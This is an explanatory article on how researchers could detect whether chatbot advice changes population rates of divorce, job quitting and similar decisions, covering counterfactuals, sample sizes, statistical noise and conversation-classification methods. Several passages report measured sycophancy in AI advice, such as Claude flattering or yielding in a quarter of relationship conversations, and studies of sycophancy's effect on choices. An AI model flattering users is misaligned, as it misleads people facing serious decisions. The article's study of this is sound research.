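# How to detect whether AI advice is changing people's life decisions across a population

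## What would count as a change in life decisions caused by AI advice

Some people ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude whether to leave a partner, take a job, move to another city or see a doctor. Requests for personal advice made up about 6% of a million Claude conversations that Anthropic analysed, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. If the answers differ, on average, from the advice people would otherwise get, they could change how often people across a population divorce, change jobs or move. No study appears to have tied AI advice to a change in any of those rates. Karthik Sarma, a physician and health AI scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, said of the effect on relationships, "we haven't measured it yet" (Haupt, 2026, *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life*).

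Most of the public evidence is press accounts of couples who separated. For *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages* (Futurism, September 2025), Harrison Dupré interviewed more than a dozen people who said that chatbots had played a key role in the end of a marriage or long relationship. One husband said his marriage had almost ended in 2023, recovered, and then broke down over about four weeks, after his wife began having long conversations with ChatGPT about him. In Washingtonian's *How AI Chatbots Are Wrecking Some Marriages Around DC* (2026), divorce lawyers report a growing number of cases involving AI but say it is rarely the sole cause.

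All of these accounts could be accurate even if the divorce rate hasn't changed. Westrick-Payne (2025), a researcher at Bowling Green State University, estimated that 986,810 women divorced in the United States in 2024. A dozen cases is about one in 80,000 of those divorces. The estimate's margin of error is 0.32 on a rate of 14.2 per 1,000 married women, or about 22,000 divorces.

Collecting more stories would not help much, because of how they reach reporters. Harrison Dupré relied mostly on one former spouse from each couple, and the article invites readers whose lives AI has affected to get in touch. Couples who consulted a chatbot and stayed together have less reason to write in, though a few have told their stories elsewhere. NDTV's *ChatGPT Saved Our Relationship* (2025) describes an American couple who use ChatGPT to settle their fights, and The Week's *How AI chatbots are ending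 marriages* includes a journalist who had it soften angry messages she was about to send her husband. These accounts don't show which outcome is more common. Harrison Dupré also concedes that some of the marriages may have been bad, in which case advice to leave may have been sound.

### Compared with what?

In 2023, Mike Brown of Kansas City asked a chatbot called Pi what to do about his 36-year marriage. After half an hour he felt sure that he should divorce. But his friends, his priest and his marriage counsellor had also advised him to file for divorce, according to *The rise of the AI gut check* (2025), a Reuters story carried by Tuoi Tre News. He might well have divorced without the chatbot, perhaps some months later, in which case Pi didn't add to the number of divorces.

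The effect of AI advice on a person is the difference between the decision they make with it and the decision they would have made without it, which researchers call the counterfactual. Without AI, some people would have asked a friend or a lawyer, some would have used a search engine or an online forum, and many would have consulted nobody.

Let Y₁ be 1 if a person divorces within, say, two years in a world with AI advice, and 0 if not. Let Y₀ be the same for a world without it. The effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀, which can be 1 (a divorce that would not have happened), −1 (a divorce averted) or 0. The change in the population's divorce rate is the average of Y₁ − Y₀ over everybody, including people who never ask a chatbot anything. Each person lives in only one of the two worlds, so researchers can't observe both values for the same person and have to compare groups instead. Last year's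 divorce rate is a poor stand-in for Y₀, because a flat rate could hide an effect if the rate would otherwise have fallen.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, ran an experiment that follows this definition closely. Participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, they were randomly assigned to chat with ChatGPT, chat with another participant, or receive no advice. Donations averaged £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 after no advice, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, since the results are compatible with AI advice lowering donations by as much as £10 relative to no advice. A donation is also a much smaller decision than a divorce. The design is still a good model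 because it has two comparison groups. Comparing the AI group with the no-advice group shows the effect on people who would otherwise have kept the problem to themselves. Comparing it with the human-advice group comes closer to the effect on people who would otherwise have asked somebody, although the human advice in this experiment came from a stranger over text rather than from an old friend.

Many studies have only one comparison group and so cover only part of the definition. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) draws on a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people thought through their careers either with an AI agent or in a written journal. Those who used the AI finished less committed to their career plans. This result is evidence of how AI compares with solitary reflection, but not of how it compares with a careers adviser or a parent.

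The alternatives may also shift as people get used to AI. After a week of asking chatbots for advice, participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) reported feeling more comfortable asking the chatbot than asking friends, acquaintances or experts, and with some versions of the chatbot they had become less comfortable with human advisers. Their behaviour may not follow these feelings. If it does, what a regular user would do if the chatbot disappeared tomorrow differs from what they would have done had chatbots never arrived. A population-level shift, meaning a change in the rate, timing or spread of a decision across a whole population, has to be measured against a world in which AI advice never arrived.

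### Four kinds of shift

The simplest kind of change is in the number of decisions. If 14 of every 1,000 married women would have divorced in a given year without AI advice, but 15 do, the advice has added one divorce per thousand. A drop to 13 would mean the advice had prevented one divorce per thousand.

Advice can also change when people make a decision they would have made anyway. People often consider divorce for months or years before taking legal steps, as Fast Company's *How AI is transforming the divorce process* (2025) notes, so the timing could easily shift. Suppose 1,000 couples who would have divorced in 2027 do so in 2026 instead. The divorce rate rises in 2026 and falls in 2027, but the total for the two years stays the same. A researcher with data for 2026 alone would report an increase. A student interviewed in DUB's *AI as a personal decision-making device* said that ChatGPT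 helped him decide when to end a relationship that was failing "for all sorts of reasons". Other apparent timing shifts are harder to classify. In Bustle's *ChatGPT Encouraged My Partner To Break Up With Me*, a man told his girlfriend that her reading of his ChatGPT history had "fast-tracked" a break-up which he attributed mostly to distance. On his account, the break-up came sooner because she found the conversations, and the advice in them may have had no effect.

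AI advice may change who makes a decision without changing how many people do. Suppose 50 workers resign from a firm every year. Before chatbots, most of them have a friend in the trade who can tell them what a competitor would pay. Afterwards, some workers without such friends resign after asking a chatbot, and some workers who have them decide to stay. If the total is still 50, only records of who resigned would show the change.

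Finally, people's choices can grow more alike or further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that talking to an AI made them more alike, in an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, including investing, giving money away and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with an AI. The chats narrowed the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely choices vary), compared with people who had no chat. This happened even though the AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The usual worry is that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, might push people further in the direction they already favoured, and 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann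 surveyed had expected the gap to widen.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports evidence of the opposite effect from three experiments on political topics. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Conlon and Schwardmann interpret those experiments as showing that ordinary models had no effect on attitudes and that only versions deliberately made more or less sycophantic changed them. Neither team studied choices that are hard to reverse, so it is still unknown whether AI advice makes people's decisions about divorce or resignation more alike or more different.

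A narrowing gap can leave the average untouched. Take 1,000 people thinking about leaving their jobs, half of them leaning towards going and half towards staying, with invented figures:

| | Leave without AI advice | Leave with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| 500 leaning towards leaving | 400 | 350 |
| 500 leaning towards staying | 50 | 100 |
| All 1,000 | 450 | 450 |

At least 100 people have decided differently, yet the resignation rate is 45% in both columns. *What Happens When Dating Goes Online* (Ershov, Fong and Yildirim, 2026) found something similar in real data. Greater use of online dating either lowered average rates of sexually transmitted disease or had no clear effect on them, but it raised rates in some parts of the population. A researcher who finds no change in an average should therefore look separately at people who began with opposite leanings, which is possible only if someone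 recorded those leanings beforehand.

### Other ways AI can move the same numbers

AI advice is a chatbot's answer to a person asking what they should do. AI can also change divorce and job figures in at least three other ways, and a study that doesn't separate these from advice will wrongly attribute their effects to advice.

AI can make the paperwork for a decision cheaper without changing the decision. Cosmopolitan describes a young woman who had already decided to divorce and relied on AI to get through it without paying for a lawyer. Cheaper paperwork can still raise the number of recorded divorces, because some couples who have separated but not divorced will now file, and others will file sooner. There are signs of a similar effect in federal civil courts, where generative AI has increased the number of Americans who bring cases without a lawyer.

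A spouse's attachment to a chatbot may also end a marriage, even if nobody asked a chatbot for advice. A lawyer in Washingtonian's article had a client whose husband sent hundreds of thousands of dollars to a creator on an adult-content site, learned that "she" was a chatbot, and carried on. The Week reports that the British service Divorce Online has seen more applications in which clients mention a romantic or emotional attachment to an app. Many couples could be affected, since one in seven young adults in relationships regularly uses a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner, according to a survey report cited in the Institute for Family Studies' *Secret Soulmates*. Lawyers who say they see more "AI divorces" are often counting these cases together with divorces that involved AI advice.

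AI also affects jobs. A worker who loses a job to AI, or leaves because AI has changed the work, appears in the same job-change statistics as one who quit on a chatbot's advice. Losing a job can also lead to a move or strain a marriage. Evidence suggests that these effects were small at first. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, which linked surveys of Danish workers and employers to administrative records, found rapid adoption of chatbots but no detectable effect on earnings. That result covers only the first years after ChatGPT's release, so studies of later periods would need to check again.

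A conversation can count as advice about one decision but not about another. Julie Neis, another of the people in the Reuters story, had already decided to leave San Francisco for France when she gave ChatGPT her criteria for a town. It recommended Uzès, population 8,300, and she moved there. ChatGPT's answer affected where she went but not whether she emigrated. Researchers have to specify which decision they are studying before deciding whether a conversation counts as advice about it.

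### From a question to a changed decision

For AI advice to shift a population's decisions, four things have to happen, and each can be measured:

1. A person facing the decision asks an AI about it. The share who do so is the exposure.
2. The answers lean one way, meaning that they differ on average from the advice the person would otherwise have had.
3. The person acts in line with the answer.
4. The person would not have done the same thing anyway.

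The chain can fail at any step, and in the experiment by Maier and colleagues it seems to have failed at the second. When advisers suggested an amount to donate, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.7 and the human advisers' averaged £35.9, so participants had hardly any difference in advice to act on.

Surveys often stop at the third step. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of a control group that had chatted about hobbies. People readily report following suggestions, including some that match what they already intended to do, so even the gap of 16 percentage points between the groups doesn't show how many people changed course because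 of AI.

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured whether patients used a medical chatbot, what it advised, and what treatment they then received. The study covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. Some patients were offered the chatbot before their appointments, and 17% of them used it. The chatbot attached warnings to most mentions of medication, including 88% of mentions of antibiotics, and recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Of the patients not offered the chatbot, 87% left with a prescription. Among those offered it, that share was 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share who had tests was 2.7 points higher than among other patients.

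The fourth step is the hard one, and most methods for studying it are ways to rule out confounders. A confounder affects both the use of AI and the decision, so it can create a false link between them. For example, unhappy spouses are probably more likely to ask a chatbot about their marriage and also more likely to divorce. Chatbot users would then divorce more often even if the advice had no effect. In the hospital, younger patients and first-time visitors used the chatbot more, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have mixed up the effect of the advice with differences in age and medical history.

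Random assignment removes this problem. Chen and colleagues randomly chose which patients received the offer, so the two groups were alike on average in age, illness and everything else, including things nobody recorded. Any later difference beyond what chance would produce must come from the offer.

The 4.6-point fall in prescriptions is the effect of offering the chatbot, because it compares all patients who were offered it with all who were not. It measures how much the chatbot changed the hospital's overall prescribing. Five in six of the patients offered the chatbot never opened it, which dilutes the result. Dividing by the share who used it gives the effect of its advice on users, 4.6 ÷ 0.17, or about 27 percentage points. This division is valid only if the offer made no difference to patients who ignored it. The result also applies only to the kind of patient who uses a chatbot when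 offered one, and others might respond differently.

Researchers cannot randomly assign AI access to whole countries, so they often have to compare places or groups that happened to get more or less of it. The standard method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a more exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. Suppose divorces rise from 10 to 12 per 1,000 married people in a region where AI use spreads quickly, and from 9 to 10 in a region where it spreads slowly. The first region's rate rose by 2 and the second's by 1, so the estimated effect is 1 additional divorce per 1,000 married people. The regions can start at different levels, but the method assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without AI, which is called the parallel trends assumption. If a large employer closed in the first region during the same years, the assumption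 fails, and the estimated effect of AI will include some divorces that the closure caused.

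## How large an effect must be before it can be seen

Advice that changes many minds has little effect on a population if few people ask for it, and so does popular advice that changes few minds. The two quantities multiply:

ΔR = e × d

- ΔR is the change that AI advice causes in the yearly rate of a decision, meaning the share of people at risk who make it. People are "at risk" if they could make the decision, so only married people are at risk of divorce.
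- e is the exposure, the share of people at risk who ask an AI about the decision during the year.
- d is the average change in the probability of acting among those who ask. If a fraction p₀ of them would have acted without AI and a fraction p₁ act with it, then d = p₁ − p₀. It is negative if the advice prevents more decisions than it prompts.

The formula assumes that the advice has no effect on people who never ask for it. This is clearly wrong if spouses are counted individually, since advice to one can end the marriage of both. Counting couples instead mostly solves the problem.

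### A divorce example

The United States has roughly 60 million married couples and 700,000 divorces a year. Suppose that in 5% of these couples, a spouse asks an AI whether to end the marriage. These couples are probably unhappier than most, so suppose that 6% of them would have divorced within the year without the advice, about five times the average risk. Suppose also that the advice raises their risk by a tenth, to 6.6%. The 5%, the 6% and the tenth are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

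Then e = 0.05, d = 0.006 and ΔR = 0.0003, or three additional divorces for every 10,000 married couples. Across 60 million couples this comes to 18,000 divorces a year, about 2.6% of the total.

A shorter calculation gives the same answer. Without AI, the 3 million couples who ask would have had 180,000 divorces, or 26% of all divorces, so a 10% increase among them raises the national total by 2.6%. The national total can't rise by a larger percentage than divorces among those who ask. Even if every divorcing couple had consulted a chatbot, a 10% increase in their risk would add only 10% to the total.

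The two base figures are close to the official ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Family Households with Married Couples* (2025) counts 62.8 million married-couple households. The CDC's summary *Marriage and Divorce* gives 672,502 divorces in 2023, but it leaves out five states, including California, so the true total is higher. Westrick-Payne's survey estimate covers every state and is close to a million. The same 18,000 divorces would be a 1.8% rise on that estimate, which would be harder to see.

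### Why the national count hides it

Even if nothing about marriage changed, the number of divorces would vary a little from year to year by chance. For a count of many separate events, the standard deviation is about the square root of the count. For 700,000 divorces, that is about 837, or 0.1% of the total. An effect of 18,000 divorces is more than 20 times as large, so a single year's figures would be enough to detect it if chance were the only obstacle.

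The actual count varies much more than that. In the CDC series for 2000 to 2023, the total rose or fell by an average of 2.3% a year up to 2019, then dropped by 15.6% in 2020 and rebounded by 10.3% in 2021. Of the 23 yearly changes, 11 were larger than 2.6%. These changes are drift, which combines real changes in divorce with changes in how states record it, and would happen with or without AI. In 2022 the count for Texas alone rose by 16,162, nearly as much as the effect in the example. In 2017 the national total rose by 14,327, but only because Georgia began reporting again after 13 years and added 36,464.

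Chance variation becomes a smaller percentage of the count as the count grows. But a recession or a court backlog affects thousands of couples at once, so the drift it causes could be just as large, in percentage terms, in a country ten times the size of the United States.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. Meeting both conditions requires an effect about 2.8 times the standard deviation of the estimate (1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Between 2001 and 2019, the number of divorces fell by an average of 1.2% a year, and the yearly changes varied around that average with a standard deviation of about 2.5%. The smallest effect detectable in a single year is therefore about 7%, or 48,000 divorces. In the example, the advice would have to raise the risk of divorce among couples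 who ask from 6% to 7.6%, an increase of more than a quarter.

This calculation is crude and probably optimistic. It leaves out the pandemic years and assumes that the whole effect arrives at once, whereas people have taken up chatbots over several years. If the 18,000 divorces built up evenly over four years, each year would add 4,500, or about 0.6%. But Jennings (2026), in *Americans saying "I do" slightly more, and divorcing less*, calculates that divorces per 1,000 married Americans fell from about 19 in 2008 to about 13 in 2024, an average fall of more than 2% a year. Against that decline, an increase due to AI would look like a slightly slower fall.

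The pandemic disrupted marriages far more abruptly than chatbots have, but the wave of divorces that many people predicted after the lockdowns never appeared in the national figures. Jake Hays of the Pew Research Center told Jennings, however, that researchers can't know for sure what the rates would have been without the pandemic.

Rising divorce counts are no easier to interpret. Australia granted 49,158 divorces in 2025, up 4.1% from 47,216 the year before, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s divorce story is changing* (2026). China recorded 1.274 million divorces in the first half of 2024, 1.331 million in the first half of 2025 and 1.383 million in the first half of 2026, rises of about 4% a year, according to Global Times' *China registers 3.275 million marriages in H1, down 264,000 year-on-year* (2026). These changes are all too big to be chance and bigger than the effect in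 the example. They happened while chatbots were spreading, but so did many other changes, and the American series often moved by as much before chatbots were available.

A survey avoids the problem of missing states but brings back sampling noise. By Westrick-Payne's margins of error for 2023 and 2024, the divorce rate among married women would have to change by about 0.4 per 1,000 between the two years, or about 28,000 divorces, to be distinguishable from chance, even at the looser 90% confidence level. Small differences in calculation also matter at this scale. The 2023 rate is 14.1 in that series, but *Refined Divorce Rate in the U.S.* (Westrick-Payne, 2025) gives 14.4, and the gap of 0.3 per 1,000 is as large as the entire effect in the example.

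### The same calculation for quitting a job

Americans quit 38.0 million jobs in 2025, at a rate of 2.0% a month, according to investingLive. This implies about 160 million jobs. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 5% of workers ask an AI during the year whether to quit, that 40% of them would have quit anyway, and that the advice raises this to 44%. The advice would then cause 320,000 additional quits, raising the year's total by 0.8%.

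The annual total fell by 1.3 million between 2024 and 2025, four times the effect in the example. The effect is even harder to detect in monthly figures, because they come from a survey of employers. The example would add about 27,000 quits a month. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quits estimated rate and level changes between December 2024 and December 2025* (2026), the smallest statistically significant change is 219,000, about eight times as many. The actual change was 139,000, which was not significant. Routine revisions can also be larger than the effect. In an annual revision, the bureau lowered its figure for quits in January 2025 by 1.7%.

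### How many people a trial needs

A randomised trial controls for drift by comparing two groups over the same period. A recession raises or lowers divorce rates in both groups, so it doesn't create a difference between them. The main obstacle is then chance variation, which a large enough trial can overcome.

Suppose a trial has n couples in each of two arms. Let p be the share of couples who would divorce without the advice, and δ the difference between the arms that the researcher wants to detect. The outcome for each couple is yes or no, with a variance of p(1 − p), so the difference between the two arms' divorce rates has a variance of about 2p(1 − p)/n. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard deviations and solving for n gives

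n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

To detect a rise in the divorce rate from 6.0% to 6.6% (p = 0.06, δ = 0.006), a researcher would need about 25,000 couples per arm (n). After a year, the researcher would expect about 1,500 divorces in one arm and 1,650 in the other. Because n is proportional to 1/δ², detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many couples.

That number assumes that everybody in one arm gets the advice and nobody in the other does. But a researcher can only offer people a tool, and many will ignore it. In the hospital trial by Chen and colleagues, only 17% of the patients offered a chatbot used it. If take-up were the same among these couples, the divorce rate in the arm offered the tool would rise by 17% of 0.6 points, or about 0.1 points. The required sample would then be 1/0.17², or about 35, times as large, which is 870,000 couples per arm. Dividing the result by take-up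 to recover the effect on users doesn't help, because it magnifies the uncertainty by the same factor.

The hospital trial could detect its effects despite low take-up because they were so large. By the same formula, detecting a 4.6-point fall in prescriptions from a starting level of 87% takes fewer than 900 patients per arm. Few people would expect offering a chatbot to change the divorce rate by 4.6 points.

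Offering the tool to all married couples would be even more wasteful. If 5% of them used it to ask about their marriage, with the same effect as before, the overall divorce rate would rise from about 1.17% to 1.20%.

| Who takes part | Divorce rate without and with the advice or offer | Couples needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Couples who ask an AI, all of whom get their assigned answer | 6.0% and 6.6% | 25,000 |
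| Couples with the same risk, of whom 17% use the tool offered | 6.0% and 6.1% | 870,000 |
| All married couples, of whom 5% use the tool offered | 1.17% and 1.20% | about 2 million |

The dilution gets worse if people in the comparison arm use a chatbot of their own, which nothing prevents. Effective take-up is the difference in use between the arms. If 60% of the comparison arm and 70% of the other arm use a chatbot, effective take-up is only 10%, and the 25,000 becomes 2.5 million.

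Randomising people after they ask the question avoids most of this increase in sample size. A company could wait until somebody asks its chatbot whether to leave their spouse, then assign them at random to one of two kinds of answer. Everybody in the trial has asked, and nearly everybody sees their assigned answer, so take-up is close to 100% and the required sample falls back to about 25,000 per arm. In the example, this is less than 2% of the couples who ask in a year. The trial also measures the effect among the same people d refers to, and the researcher can get e from a survey and multiply the two.

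However, such a trial normally compares one AI answer with another, for instance the usual answer with one that recommends talking to a counsellor first. It can compare AI advice with no AI advice only if the company is willing to turn some people away. Two answers may also differ less in their effects than advice and no advice do. If the difference is 0.3 points instead of 0.6, the trial needs 100,000 couples per arm. The researcher must also find out who divorced, perhaps a year later, and enroll extra couples at the start to make up for those who drop out of contact.

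### What a null result rules out

Suppose the trial with 25,000 couples per arm finds 1,500 divorces in each. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of about 0.4 percentage points to a rise of the same size. The researcher can rule out the 0.6-point rise in the example. But a rise of 0.4 points among 3 million couples would still mean about 12,500 extra divorces a year, so even this large trial couldn't show that AI advice has no effect on the number of divorces.

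A small trial can rule out only large effects. With 1,000 couples per arm, the smallest detectable effect is a rise of 3 percentage points in the risk of divorce, from 6% to 9%. If such a trial found no difference, the confidence interval would still extend to a rise of 2 points, or more than 60,000 extra divorces a year nationally. Describing this result as "no significant effect" would be accurate but very misleading. A report of a null result should therefore give the interval, preferably converted into a number of decisions per year. Even a narrow interval doesn't rule out opposite effects on different couples that cancel out in the average.

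### Testing many outcomes

Researchers who don't know where an effect might appear may test many decisions and groups, which makes them more likely to find an effect that isn't there. Suppose a team tests five decisions (divorce, quitting, moving, choosing a degree and starting a treatment) in each of four age groups, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test. If AI advice affects none of these decisions and the 20 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

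The Bureau of Labor Statistics tests changes in the number of people quitting their jobs for 32 industries, regions and totals at the 90% level, so about three would be significant by chance in a year when nothing had changed. Ten were significant between December 2024 and December 2025, which suggests that some of the changes were real, although several of the categories overlap. One was a rise of 22,000 in the information sector, where a change of 16,000 was enough to be significant. Someone looking for an effect of AI could easily attribute this rise to AI, because the sector includes software publishers. But quits also rose significantly in hotels and restaurants and in mining, and fell significantly in professional and business services.

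State divorce rates are noisier and carry the same danger. Westrick-Payne gives a 2024 rate of 20.7 per 1,000 married women for Oklahoma, with a margin of error of 2.6, and 18.7 for Wyoming, with a margin of 5.6. An effect of 0.3 would be too small to detect in either state. Yet a researcher who tested for a yearly change in all 50 states and the District of Columbia at the 90% level would find about five statistically significant changes even if no true rate had changed.

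The simplest protection against false alarms is to name one main outcome, one group and one period before seeing the data, and to treat any other finding as a suggestion for the next study. A team that needs all 20 tests can divide the permitted false-alarm risk by 20, so that each result must pass at 0.25% instead of 5%. This keeps the overall risk at 5% or below, but raises the number of couples needed in the example from 25,000 to about 48,000 per arm.

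## Finding out who asks AI for advice: surveys and conversation records

The divorce example assumed that in 5% of married couples a spouse asks an AI whether to end the marriage. A researcher can replace this guess with a measurement by studying conversation records, most of which are on AI companies' servers, or by surveying people. The records show what people asked and how the chatbot answered. A survey can include people who never use a chatbot and establish who is married.

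### Sorting conversations that nobody reads

Users tell chatbots things they would not want an employee to see, and there are far too many conversations for employees to read anyway. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic uses AI models to do the reading:

1. The company draws a random sample. If it draws from the chatbot's replies, long conversations are more likely to be picked, because they contain more replies. If it draws from a list of conversations, each has the same chance.
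2. A model can screen the sample by answering a yes-or-no question about each conversation. Anthropic used such a question to find conversations about politics and voting around the 2024 US election.
3. A model summarises what the user wanted in at most two sentences, leaving out names, places and other identifying details.
4. Software turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups. A model names each group after reading 50 summaries from inside it and 50 that are close but outside.
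5. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
6. A model reads the remaining group descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

Analysts then work with the group descriptions and counts. The team estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so a company could easily afford to repeat it every month.

The privacy protection has limits. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, employees have no access to raw conversations when the company uses Clio for research, but a separate version for safety work can link results back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues tested their safeguards experimentally but offer no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from such summaries.

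Minimum group sizes also limit what researchers can learn about rare decisions. For an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, researchers ran pre-approved queries that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to the United Nations University. If a sample contained 225 people asking whether to end a marriage, a researcher could report the total. But five equal age groups would have only 45 people each, so the queries would return no results for any of them.

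### How far to trust the sorting

Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. It put 94% in the right one of 20 categories, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. People also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the system's summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some requests. The system could therefore miss questions about life decisions, for example when a person brings up their marriage halfway through a conversation about something else.

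This level of accuracy is good enough for common topics but not for rare ones. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is about whether to end a marriage, and that a classifier (here, an AI model with instructions for sorting text) catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 950 correctly and 9,990 wrongly. The topic would appear to make up 1.1% of conversations, eleven times its true share of 0.1%.

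A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them:

true share = (q − f)/(s − f)

Here q is the share of conversations flagged, s is the share of relevant conversations that the classifier catches, and f is the share of irrelevant ones that it wrongly flags. With q = 0.01094, s = 0.95 and f = 0.01, the formula gives the true share, 0.001. But if the researcher believes that f is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the estimate doubles to 0.002. Estimating f to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 conversations labelled by people, and the system is designed so that people don't read the conversations. Running a second, stricter classifier on the flagged conversations would reduce the problem, but people would still have to check that classifier.

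### What people ask Claude

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out 37,657 in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives, such as questions beginning "Should I…?", and left out requests for facts or general opinions. Those 37,657 conversations are about 6% of the 639,000, which is the figure most reports of the study quote.

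Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. The other five categories were parenting, law, ethics, spirituality and personal development, and about 2% of conversations fitted none of the nine. Each conversation counted once, under its most prominent topic, so one about quitting a job to save a marriage would appear under careers or relationships but not both.

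The relationships category contains about 4,500 conversations, or 0.7% of the 639,000. It covers many topics besides divorce, such as how to talk to a crush. Anthropic has not said how many of these people were deciding whether to leave a spouse. If one in 20 were, there would be about 225 of them, and errors at the rates in the previous example would far outnumber them. The same error rates would affect the overall 6% much less, lowering it only to about 5%.

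The researchers also used a classifier to rate each conversation for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as far as they deserved and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones, possibly in part because users pushed back in 21% of them, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

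These rates are specific to the models studied. Anthropic used the findings to train Claude Opus 4.7. In a test that started from conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7's rate of sycophancy on relationships was half that of Opus 4.6. A researcher comparing divorce rates over several years would be studying the advice of several models.

In 22% of the conversations, people mentioned having also sought support from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The true share is probably higher, since people who had sought other support had no particular reason to tell Claude. Other users said they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. These remarks are among the few clues in a transcript to what people would have done without AI, but Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or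 whom people would have asked instead.

Checking the classifiers was difficult because the researchers could read only conversations that users had chosen to share through the feedback button. They checked a small subset of those. People who send feedback may have unusual conversations, so the error rates in that subset may not apply to other conversations.

### Why OpenAI's figure is so much higher

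In November 2026 Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and that nearly half of these concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. The 15% figure comes from an internal document that an OpenAI employee shared with the newspaper (Faisal, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, 2026). OpenAI has not published the figure. Other coverage, such as Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026), repeats the number from the same document, so it isn't independent confirmation.

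The two shares don't show that people ask ChatGPT for advice two and a half times as often as they ask Claude, because nobody outside OpenAI can check what its researchers counted as life advice. A slightly wider definition can change such a figure a great deal. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that 28.1% of requests in OpenAI's data were for "practical advice", nearly twice the share for life advice on the same product.

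Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* shows the same sensitivity within one set of conversations. Researchers analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a year of records shared by a panel of 73,852 people in the United States. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of the conversations. When a classifier was used to check every conversation for any health content, including emotional support, the share was 22%. Emotional support made up a fifth of the 22%, so including it explains less than half of the difference.

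People also use Claude and ChatGPT for different things. Software development made up about 40% of Claude conversations in a sample from December 2025, whereas Rijo puts coding help at 4.6% of ChatGPT requests. If software also made up 40% of the conversations in Anthropic's guidance study, advice made up about 10% of the rest. Much of the gap between 6% and 15% could therefore come from programmers' heavy use of Claude, since their coding questions add to the total but aren't requests for advice.

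Neither share is the exposure that the formula ΔR = e × d requires, since both are shares of conversations, not of people facing a decision. The difference can be very large:

| Share | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | People asking what they should do in their own lives | Claude conversations, after filtering for unique users |
| 15% | Life advice, by an unpublished definition | ChatGPT conversations |
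| 10.2% | Health as the main subject | ChatGPT conversations in the Rutgers panel |
| 49% | At least one conversation with health as a main or secondary subject | People in the Rutgers panel |

Almost half of the panel had asked about health at some point in the year, although only a tenth of the conversations were mainly about it. Filtering for unique users, as Anthropic did, prevents heavy users from dominating the count but can still miss people who ask for guidance. Someone whose sampled conversation was about a spreadsheet may have asked about their marriage the week before. If each conversation had an independent 6% chance of being a request for guidance, a user with 30 conversations would have an 84% chance of asking at least once. The real figure must be lower, because some people ask repeatedly and others never do, but the 6% is little help in estimating how much lower.

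Finding the right denominator is just as hard. To estimate the share of married users exposed to advice about divorce, a researcher needs to know how many users are married, and users rarely mention this when they ask for help with something unrelated, such as a spreadsheet.

### Signs that somebody acted

Some people return to a conversation and describe what they did. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such remarks in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. (Faisal attributes the 6% figure to this sample, but it comes from the guidance study of spring 2026.)

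The team wanted to know how often a conversation could lead a person to believe something false, make a value judgement that isn't really their own, or act against their own values. They call these outcomes disempowerment. A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, "mild" means that a user asks for direction on minor decisions but keeps control, "moderate" means that they hand over some significant decisions, and "severe" means that they hand over many decisions in different areas of life.

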